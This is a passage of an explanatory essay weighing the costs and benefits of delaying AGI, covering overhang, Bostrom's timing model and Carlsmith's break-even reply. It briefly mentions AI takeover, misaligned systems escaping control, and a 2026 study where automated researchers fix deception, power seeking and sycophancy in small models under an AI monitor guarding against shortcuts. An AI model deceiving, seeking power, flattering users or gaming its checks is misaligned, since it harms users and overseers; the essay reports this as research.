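4. During a delay, people would do enough of the work to make AGI noticeably safer.
5. Therefore a delay would lower the risk from AGI.

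A delay only postpones the danger unless people use the time to reduce it. Suppose AGI built in 2030 would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governments delay it until 2033. If researchers learn nothing in that time and institutions don't improve, the chance in 2033 is still 20%. People would have had three more years before facing the danger, which is worth something. If work done during the delay cut the chance to 12%, the risk would fall by two-fifths. Even then, governments would have to weigh that benefit against what people lose by waiting.

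Some people reject the argument because they expect AGI to be safe without much extra work. Others think no amount of research would make superintelligence safe, in which case a permanent ban makes more sense than a bridge. Still others expect AI systems to do the necessary research so quickly that a long delay would add little.

### How the argument developed

Many people who feared an AI catastrophe once dismissed deliberately slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) called this a double standard, because they would spend decades on the extremely ambitious project of making superintelligence safe but treated persuading people not to build it as hopeless. Grace had no firm view on which restrictions would help, but she thought the first guess about whether to slow some AI research should be "probably", and that people should examine the options before rejecting them.

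One objection she considered was that slowing AI is futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway. She replied that each year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. Relations between countries might also improve. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 early in the covid pandemic, so during a one-year delay, support might grow enough to extend it by several more years.

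Grace also doubted that a year or two was the most anyone could gain. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Regulators can therefore hold back a valuable technology for decades. But the example also shows that a long delay can do great harm and may achieve nothing.

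Some of the benefits on Grace's list don't require anyone to do safety work. She thought it would generally be better to face the danger after a couple of years of random events than today. But random events can also make things worse. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply, says that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures. He considers the present situation better than average because several developers are competing, democracies control the chip supply chain, and there is little unused compute. If he is right, a new draw would probably be worse. This would be a good answer to Grace if a delay brought only random events, but the bridge argument relies on deliberate work to improve the odds.

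Grace pointed out that regulators don't need to understand a technology to slow it down, since clumsy rules do that all the time. But to make a delay useful, they would need to understand enough to protect the right research, which is much harder because safety and capabilities research overlap.

#### The "buying time" debate

A few weeks before Grace's essay, Akash (2022) and two co-authors started a debate about "buying time" with *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. They wrote that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment. They wanted to reduce this to about 50% and move the rest to projects that would slow AI, mostly by persuading AI researchers and companies to be more careful.

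Their main argument was that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. A commenter, Emrik, expressed this as a formula:

total work = N × w × t

where N is the number of researchers, w is how much each does in a year, and t is the number of years left. If 300 people work on alignment, an average researcher contributes about 0.3% of the work each year. Someone who instead spent the year trying to slow AI would break even by delaying it by 0.3% of a year, or about 29 hours. With 3,000 researchers, a delay of less than three hours would be enough. The value of extra time therefore rises with the number of people who use it. An additional researcher, by contrast, probably contributes less as the field grows, because others have already made the easiest discoveries.

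Another commenter, Linch, estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, so slowing AI might be 100 times less efficient than doing alignment research. This ratio follows from the same formula. If progress were proportional to the number of people working on it, removing one of the 30,000 for a year would delay AI by about 18 minutes. That delay would give the 300 alignment researchers a combined hundredth of a person-year of extra work. A campaigner would therefore have to offset the work of 100 capabilities researchers to contribute as much as one alignment researcher.

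Emrik replied that the number of people advancing AI makes both slowing it and aligning it harder, so it cancels out of the comparison. Linch disagreed, because AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety method but would resist a delay, and would resist it more as more people's careers and incomes depended on progress. Linch's objection is convincing against trying to persuade researchers one at a time, but weaker against regulation, because a single law can slow the whole industry. The multiplier is therefore a better argument for governments to act than for most alignment researchers to change jobs.

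Other commenters on Akash's post worried that attempts to gain time could backfire. Max Clarke argued that a clumsy campaign might make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later, whereas a failed alignment project would usually do no harm. Another commenter replied that alignment research had often advanced capabilities too. Jan Kulveit thought that anyone the post could easily persuade was probably unsuited to the work. Emrik initially called the multiplier perhaps the most important thing he had read on the forum, but later became much less optimistic about it.

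Emrik also raised a problem with his own formula, which gives every hour of work the same value whether it comes early or late. Early hours may be worth more, because a good alignment idea can spread and make other researchers more productive.

### What added time is worth

A slightly better model allows the value of work to change as AI develops:

value of a delay = sum over the added time of (work done × usefulness at that stage) − costs of waiting

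Suppose 1,000 researchers work on alignment, and a year of one person's work is worth one unit while AI is far from dangerous and five units when it is close. A year of delay is then worth 1,000 units if it comes early and 5,000 if it comes late, before subtracting the downsides of waiting. If the researchers do nothing useful, only the downsides remain. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how usefulness changes, but the example illustrates what people disagree about, which is how useful the research would be, when it would be most useful, and whether it would outweigh the downsides of waiting.

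The number of researchers also changes. *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) cites alignment researcher Paul Christiano's observation that the alignment community was growing faster than the machine-learning community. If the field doubled before AI became dangerous, the year of delay added late would be worth 10,000 units. Rushing to dangerous AI while the field is still growing quickly would lose much of the work a larger field could do.

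A restriction can also reduce the time researchers have later. Suppose a pause adds a year now but speeds up later progress enough that researchers lose six months near the dangerous stage. With the same number of researchers throughout, the pause breaks even if late time is twice as useful as early time, and does more harm than good if late time is five times as useful.

#### Why late time may be more useful

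People often call the period shortly before companies deploy critical models "crunch time". *Slowing AI*, an essay on what extra time is good for, lists several advantages of that period besides better test subjects and more help from AI. Governments and companies would be more aware of the risk, and a company could spend time and money making a particular model safe, which it can't do before the model exists. But more people would be competing for influence by then, and the world might be changing too fast to plan easily.

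felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities where preparation is most useful but AI isn't yet seriously dangerous. Different dangers may have different windows. The best time to prepare for mass unemployment, for example, might be when the first workers are losing their jobs, because governments would then face the most pressure to act. A window can also move. Researchers who have studied one generation of models for long enough will start to run out of useful experiments, and will need slightly more capable models to learn much more. For this reason, he prefers a slowdown to a complete stop in most cases.

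#### Why early time also counts

Some useful work doesn't require AI that is close to being dangerous. Governments can negotiate treaties and pass laws, universities can train researchers, and engineers can develop tamper-proof chips, which would take several years in any case. Similarly, Enrico Fermi's team worked out how to use control rods before starting the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

Even if nine-tenths of useful alignment work had to wait until models were nearly dangerous, the tenth that could be done earlier might take many years. One project often depends on the results of another, so hiring ten times as many people wouldn't make the work go ten times as fast. It would therefore be a mistake to leave this work until the last tenth of the time before AGI.

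Gloor argues against waiting for crunch time before slowing AI. People might not recognise it when it came, and in May 2023 he thought it might already have begun. Better methods would keep getting more out of the same compute, so a limit on compute couldn't hold AI just below the dangerous level indefinitely. The only way to gain more time would be to start slowing down earlier. He also doubts that AI systems would help with the hardest parts of alignment, because they would first become good at tasks that are easy to automate.

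AI has become far more capable since Gloor wrote, so researchers now have much better models to study than a strict limit in 2023 would have allowed. In that respect, the people who preferred to wait were right. But it is still true, as Gloor's argument assumes, that slowing AI too late could be impossible to correct, while slowing it too early might only waste some time and money.

A government can usually slow AI now and still slow it later. *Slowing AI* argues that restrictions that work would make similar ones more likely later. A company's lead over its rivals is an exception, because a company that gives up its lead by slowing down can't use that lead again. A temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would hold back the leaders while others caught up, whereas making compute more expensive would slow everyone by roughly the same amount.

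Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AGI takes longer to arrive, people have more time to build up resources and improve their understanding before the critical period. But it also argues that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future, which would reduce the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

#### Whether faster progress now would be safer

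Grace mentions the opposite proposal, to speed AI up now so that it has to progress more slowly later. Developers can't increase spending on training 3.5x a year forever. Once they reach their spending limit, training compute will grow mainly because chips get cheaper, which on the recent trend means about 1.5x a year instead of 5x. If methods kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow only 4.5x a year instead of 15x. Reaching that slower period sooner might give researchers more time with advanced models.

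Gloor replies that this works only if AGI requires more compute than developers can buy before they reach the spending limit. If AGI arrives while spending is still growing quickly, faster progress now makes it arrive sooner. He thinks nobody can be confident enough that AGI is far off to take that chance. Grace considers the case for speed plausible but says it could go either way.

### Overhang

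A temporary restriction may cause no lasting delay, because chips and methods can keep improving while it is in force. Suppose a government bans new record-sized training runs for six months, while the compute available for training grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year. Together, these raise the effective compute available for training 15x a year, or √15 ≈ 3.9x in six months.

| Time since the ban began | Effective compute of the largest run without a ban | With a six-month ban and complete catch-up |
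|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Just before 6 months | 3.9 | 1 |
| Just after 6 months | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 15 | 15 |

When the ban ends, developers can return to the path they would have followed without it. Progress is also steeper, since effective compute could rise 3.9x from one model to the next, instead of the normal growth of about 1.25x a month. A large training run takes months, so developers might need some time to catch up fully.

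The earlier calculation, in which a six-month halt in compute growth gained 3.6 months, assumed that nothing accumulated during the halt, while the example above assumes that everything does. A real pause would probably fall somewhere between them.

#### The 2023 open letter

The best-known proposal for a short pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It proposed that companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, but no leading company paused.

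If companies had paused for six months, and chips and methods had improved at the rates above, a company could then have trained a model with about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over twice GPT-4's compute, using methods 1.7 times as efficient. Companies could also have spent the pause preparing their next large runs, as they often do after releasing a model. The pause's value would have depended almost entirely on how good the safety protocols were and whether companies followed them afterwards.

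felipecalerof's main criticism is that the pause would have gained time in 2023 but not later, when researchers would know much more about the dangers and could do more about them. He doesn't object to targeting training runs, but thinks that a restriction would have to last much longer to be worthwhile.

#### Less useful or actually harmful

Critics of pauses use "overhang" for different arguments. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. The six-month example supports only the first claim. If progress returns to its old path, AGI arrives when it would have anyway, which is disappointing but not obviously dangerous.

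*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden AI progress is harmful because it gives people less time to see what a new system does, correct it and intervene before a more capable one arrives. The essay attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such progress. A company that went from one model to another with 3.9 times the effective compute would skip the models in between, including some that might have revealed a problem while it was still manageable. The harm depends on how much people would have learned from those models. A 3.9-fold jump isn't enormous, given that training compute alone rose more than sixtyfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

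#### What accumulates under each restriction

The size of an overhang depends on what a government restricts, because whatever it doesn't restrict can keep growing. The figures below use the same growth rates and assume that people save everything they can't use during a six-month restriction.

| What the government restricts | What accumulates | Largest jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Chips and better methods | 3.9x |
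| New data centres | Chips waiting for somewhere to run | 2.2x |
| Growth in research compute | Chips in use by customers, and untested ideas | 2.2x, plus any gain from the ideas |
| Research on methods | Untested ideas | 1.7x |
| Chip production | New chip designs and unfilled orders | Little at first, because factories need time to make the chips |
| Publication | Findings that companies keep secret | Mainly a jump by followers, not the leaders |

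A ban on large training runs therefore leaves the largest overhang, even though it is one of the narrower restrictions. A moratorium on chip production leaves a smaller one because developers can use better methods as soon as they find them, and factories would need time to make the missing chips once it ended. The ban on research probably leaves a smaller overhang than the table shows, since researchers would still have to test the ideas they had saved.

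### Shifting the curve and stretching it

felipecalerof distinguishes between shifting the curve of AI progress to the right, so that every stage comes later, and stretching it, so that the most important stages last longer. He argues that short pauses at best shift the curve. A restriction stretches it only if it is still in force while AI passes through the critical window.

Suppose the window covers a fifteenfold increase in effective compute, which normally takes a year. Suppose also that 1,000 researchers are working on alignment and that, as before, their time is five times as useful inside the window.

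| Policy | Change in time before the window | Change in time inside it | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause long before the window, without catch-up | +6 months | None | +500 |
| Six-month pause long before the window, with complete catch-up | None | None | 0 |
| Six-month pause ending at the start of the window, with complete catch-up | +6 months | −6 months | −2,000 |
| Growth at half the normal rate throughout the window | None | +12 months | +5,000 |

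The pause that ends at the start of the window does badly because AI then jumps halfway through the window. The table exaggerates the loss, since usefulness wouldn't increase fivefold at an exact point. Researchers who spent six months just outside the window would probably learn nearly as much as researchers just inside it. felipecalerof describes the window as a continuum whose position nobody knows for certain. But the slowdown still does much better than the pause unless early time is about as useful as late time.

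Larsen, who discussed the same plan as Kokotajlo in Axios, also wants to slow the development of superintelligence. He hopes governments could spread it over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Halving the growth rate, so that effective compute grew about 3.9x a year, would require a strict cap on training compute. If methods improved 3x a year, developers could increase training compute by only about 30% a year. If methods improved 6x a year, officials would have to lower the cap by about a third each year to hold effective compute to the same growth. Slowing growth with a training cap alone would therefore be difficult if methods improved quickly, which is another reason to limit research compute.

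A slowdown also creates an overhang. After two years at half the growth rate, developers would have increased effective compute 15x instead of 225x, leaving room for a 15-fold jump. A two-year pause would leave room for a 225-fold jump. felipecalerof warns that a growing overhang makes a restriction harder to enforce, because more people can afford to exceed the limit and anyone who does so gains more. Governments would therefore need to end the slowdown gradually, or keep it until researchers had dealt with the danger or progress had slowed for other reasons.

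He thinks a complete pause could still be the better choice if a small increase in capabilities could make AI suddenly dangerous and there were no reliable warning signs. It could also be better if researchers needed so long to prepare that AI would become dangerous before they finished, even with very slow progress.

### How large an overhang would become

The estimates above assume that chips and methods keep improving at their old rates during a restriction. On similar assumptions, a critic replying to *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that a three-year pause could end in a 32,000-fold jump. With growth of 15x a year, the jump would be about 3,400-fold, and if methods improved 6x a year, it would be 27,000-fold. The critic's figure is therefore plausible if neither chips nor methods improve more slowly during the pause, but at least one of them probably would over three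 years.

Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. felipecalerof argues that chipmakers would then improve their products more slowly, because they learn by making chips and spread their costs over large sales. He expects this slowdown to matter during a five-year restriction but not a six-month one, since suppliers would keep working through a short pause.

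Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which strengthens this reply. Suppose a ban lasted two years and companies didn't become willing to spend more on a training run. Chips would become about 2.2 times as cost-effective and methods nine times as efficient, so effective compute could jump 20x when the ban ended. That is much less than 225x, and it would leave developers almost 11 months behind where they would have been without the ban. If a lack of experiments also slowed progress in methods, the lasting delay would be longer.

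felipecalerof also points out that AI chips are already scarce. If customers wanted every chip that companies no longer used for training, few chips would sit idle. But this reply partly conflicts with the argument about weaker demand, because chipmakers with plenty of customers would have good reason to keep improving their chips and building factories. Companies could also move chips back to training when a ban ended, although they would have to give up some revenue to do so. Scarcity would make an overhang more expensive to use, but it wouldn't prevent one. felipecalerof says that it is hard to be confident about any of these effects.

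History gives some reason to doubt that large overhangs are common. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagined a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities during which hardware kept improving. He looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after a similar delay and found none. A commenter at AI Impacts, which published the post, replied that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops when people stop working on it. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison, although cheaper chips alone would produce a much smaller jump than the critic's estimate.

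#### Releasing an overhang in stages

A government could also avoid a sudden jump by lifting a restriction gradually. Gloor suggests a compute limit that changed over time and a commission of experts that could authorise larger training runs it considered safe and important. Companies with good security that passed safety tests might be allowed larger runs sooner. felipecalerof's safety cases would work in a similar way.

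After the two-year ban in the example, officials could allow the 20-fold increase in three steps of about 2.7x each. Developers would train and test models at each level before moving to the next, so researchers could study systems that a sudden jump would skip. This would take longer than a single jump, and chips and methods would keep improving, so officials might need more than three steps.

Staged approval also makes the end of a delay depend on safety progress. A six-month pause ends after six months even if nobody has done any safety work, whereas a commission could refuse the next step until researchers had solved specific problems. But the commission would need reliable safety tests, and it would have to withstand growing pressure from companies and rival governments. If safety research stalled, the commission would have to choose between prolonging the restriction and approving models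 that nobody knew how to make safe.

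## The case against waiting

Even if a delay made AI safer, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. About 170,000 people die every day. Opponents of delay argue that its supporters give these deaths too little weight, and that the usual reason for doing so depends on questionable moral assumptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that reason in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by how much total well-being they produce, should care far more about safety than speed. Each year of delay postpones a much better world, but an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, would destroy nearly all the value of the future. Even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made such a catastrophe less likely.

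If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, for example, delaying its best period by a year would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add ten million years on average. On this view, almost any delay that reduces the risk is worth it.

### Counting only people alive today

Whether to wait depends partly on whether future generations count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when to launch superintelligence under what philosophers call a person-affecting view, here meaning that only the welfare of people who already exist matters. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

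He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is so low that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

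(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation is based only on average life expectancy. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by this measure, it would also be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

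#### How long to wait

Governments don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next considers how long to wait if safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is how fast the risk declines (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The starting risk isn't in this formula. It affects only how long the risk takes to reach the stopping point. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

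| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait from a 20% risk | From 50% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk halves every year, people who start at 99% should wait only 2.3 years longer than people who start at 20%. If researchers remove 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk, because too many people would die during the wait while safety barely improved.

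The results for slow progress are also the least reliable. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It drops back to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if people are moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives as well. If the risk halves every year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

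The figure of 1,400 years, which some commenters called arbitrary, hardly affects the timing. If survivors lived forever, the stopping point for a 10% yearly fall would be 19.2% instead of 18.6%.

#### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Like felipecalerof, Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive late in development, and he assumes a burst of progress once AGI exists. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk a year until AGI arrives, then remove it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. In this scenario, the best pause after AGI arrives is a little over nine months.

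If people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would do best in this scenario to build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He goes further than felipecalerof by suggesting that faster progress before AGI could be good. That conclusion depends on rates of safety progress that he chose for illustration.

The best launch date also differs between people. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait than healthy young people, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off would set an earlier date.

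In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as arguing for faster AI development, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and probably has fewer years left than the average person in Bostrom's model, so people's views don't simply follow their life expectancy. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he told commenters that the person-affecting view might be only one part of a plausible moral view. But he warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by becoming permanent because people kept finding reasons to delay the launch.

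### The break-even rule

A simple rule summarizes most of this reasoning. Let m be the share of people who die each year and r the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it now. Suppose safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths.

If developers launch now, each person has a 1 − r chance of surviving. If they wait a year and researchers reduce the risk by d, each person must first survive the year and then the launch. Waiting gives people a better chance if

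(1 − m)(1 − r + d) > 1 − r

Because m is small, this is nearly the same as

d > m(1 − r)

If 0.75% of people die each year and the risk from AI is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if researchers can reduce the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (0.75% × 0.8), to below 19.4%. In a world of eight billion people, about 60 million would die during that year. An immediate launch would have saved 80% of them on average, or 48 million, which is 0.6% of eight billion.

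To justify waiting, researchers would need to remove a much larger share of a small risk each year than of a large one. The share is less than a hundredth when the risk is 50%, but about a seventh when it is 5%. Waiting therefore gets harder to justify as AI becomes safer, even if research continues at the same rate.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only the next year. If researchers achieved nothing measurable for three years and then solved a major problem in the fourth, the rule would favour launching in the first year, although waiting four years could be much better. A longer delay is worthwhile only if the total fall in risk outweighs all the deaths during that time.

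It also assumes deaths would stop as soon as developers launched safe superintelligence. But new treatments would take time to develop and might never reach everyone. If superintelligence prevented only half of ordinary deaths, the break-even fall in the example would be about 0.3 points instead of 0.6.

The rule also doesn't account for outcomes worse than death. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that superintelligence could trap people in permanent servitude or suffering, which would justify more caution. But Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make launching less dangerous than the rule assumes.

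Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. One commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could change the best launch date by decades. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the harm of waiting, and he thinks the chance is much lower.

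Finally, the rule gives no weight to people born in the future, and even a modest concern for them makes a large difference. Another commenter proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formulas then allow a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

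### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that delay does harm but thinks Bostrom significantly overestimates how much. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out why the figures differ.

He is right for short delays. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million, or about 0.75% of the population. That rate is low because many people are young. It would be too low for a delay of several decades, because people alive today would grow old and die at a higher rate.

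If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to more than 11 years. The true figure would be lower, because the death rate among people now alive would rise during those years.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to civilisation, which an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might destroy while it waits for superintelligence. He puts this background existential risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, rounding up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, m in the break-even rule is 0.1%. At a 20% risk from AI, waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a seventh of the reduction needed when the rule is applied to individual deaths.

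Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission. He estimates that the risk from AI needs to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

The background risk could change during a delay. Weaker AI systems might lower it by helping defend against pandemics, or raise it by helping someone create one. Superintelligence might also fail to remove the background dangers, at least at first.

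Carlsmith also criticises some supporters of delay. They sometimes speak as if a 1% risk from AI would justify a pause however fast research was reducing it, or want restrictions to last until someone can prove that AI is safe. His figures imply that, even if only the survival of civilisation matters, waiting at a 1% risk is justified only if researchers remove about a tenth of the danger each year. Waiting until AI is proven safe could eventually be more dangerous than launching it.

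*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the dangers of waiting against those of launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

Some effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, make a different objection. They argue that defending delay with the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* relies on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't support.

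An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build their own. If those systems were conscious and lived good lives, a utilitarian would have to count their well-being too, and an AI takeover might then destroy much less value than an asteroid. The human deaths would still be a terrible loss, but people would also die because of a delay. Suppose a ten-year pause cut everyone's risk of death from AI from 2% to 1%, while 68 million people a year died of causes that advanced AI could have prevented. The pause would lead to 680 million deaths, about 8% of the world's population, to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

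The critics complain that supporters of delay rarely defend it on utilitarian grounds, for example by showing that AI systems wouldn't be conscious or would create a lot of suffering. The critics don't deny that a utilitarian could make such a case.

One good reply is that the critics haven't shown that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences that matter morally. The critics answer that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation might also be better than ours.

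Another reply is that future humans would share much of our biology and culture, so they would probably value many of the things we do, but AI systems that had escaped human control might care about nothing we consider worthwhile. The critics respond that developers train AI on human writing, so its values wouldn't be arbitrary, and that people's values already differ widely. However, misalignment means developers have failed to give AI the values they intended, so training on human writing offers limited reassurance.

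The objection also fails to defeat the argument from future generations unless AI would replace humanity with something almost as good. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one, the AI risk is 20% and the background existential risk is 0.1% a year. The fall in AI risk needed for delay to break even then rises from 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points a year, which is still small. It reaches about 1 point only if the AI civilisation would be worth nine-tenths as much as a human one.

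People can also value humanity's survival without being utilitarians. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how many do. One pointed to governments' plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad.

The simplest reply is that delay could pass the test even if future people are given no weight. One defender of delay accepted that a pause would leave people alive today worse off overall if it reduced the risk by less than about 1 percentage point a year, but expected a considerably larger reduction. The critics' example assumes a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

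### What each side must believe about safety progress

The table starts from a 20% risk and shows how low the risk would have to fall for a delay to be better than launching immediately. The first two columns of results count only people alive today, and the last counts only the survival of civilisation. As in the break-even rule, safe superintelligence is assumed to end the background danger completely.

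| Length of delay | Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | Carlsmith's 0.75% death rate | Carlsmith's 0.1% existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17.9% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| 3 years | 13.7% | 18.2% | 19.8% |
| 10 years | Impossible | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| 30 years | Impossible | Impossible | 17.6% |

"Impossible" means that even perfectly safe AI wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay. At the lower death rate, someone who opposes a three-year delay for the sake of people alive today must either believe that researchers would reduce the risk by less than about 2 points in that time or have another objection, such as the harm from rivalry between states or concentrated power. Supporters of a ten-year delay must expect the risk to fall by more than 6 points, and somewhat more if they account for the ageing of the population.

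A 30-year delay makes sense only for people who give substantial weight to future generations and believe that safety research would keep making progress for decades without finishing early. At a background risk of 0.1%, waiting would benefit civilisation for about 29 years if researchers removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but for only about seven years if they removed half.

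## Whether the work can be done in the time gained

In September, Amodei wrote that people who called for a pause in 2023 had no good answer when asked what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks there is a good answer now, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

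The most common proposal for using the time is alignment research, by people or AI systems. Other proposals are to raise human intelligence, copy human brains in software, or strengthen laws, inspections and defences. Some of this work takes days and some would take decades. A restriction that gives time for one kind of work can block another.

### Alignment research by people

Alignment researchers develop training methods that make models more honest and obedient, tests that reveal hidden faults, and ways to inspect what happens inside a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the usual routine for fixing a known fault. A researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works in new situations without making the model worse at other things. The routine is slow, and researchers' time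 is still the bottleneck.

Estimates of how long the whole task would take differ widely. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while MIRI's treaty drafters think a halt might have to last decades. Neither bases its figure on a measured rate of progress. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

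The estimates differ largely because people disagree about what is left to solve. If most of the danger comes from faults that researchers can already see in today's models, a year or two of concentrated work might remove much of it. But some faults may appear only in systems smarter than the people checking them. Nobody knows how to run a convincing experiment on those faults, so the number of years needed can't be estimated.

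Hardware rules would do little harm to most of this work, since researchers can test many ideas on small models. Researchers would also need access to the best existing models, which companies control. A cap on research compute could hurt safety work if safety experiments counted toward it, because companies would have to choose between those experiments and ones that improved their products. Officials could avoid this by reserving part of the allowance for safety.

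There are also few people to do the work. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, which is a main reason he puts so much hope in automated alignment research, where AI systems do most of the work.

### Alignment research by AI systems

The best evidence so far on what automated researchers can do comes from experiments that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known alignment failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, power seeking, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

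For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and posted the score where the others could read it. The rules forbade agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on test questions, and an AI monitor read their code to enforce this.

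Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. A method that did nothing for one benchmark would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing a fault in only one setting.

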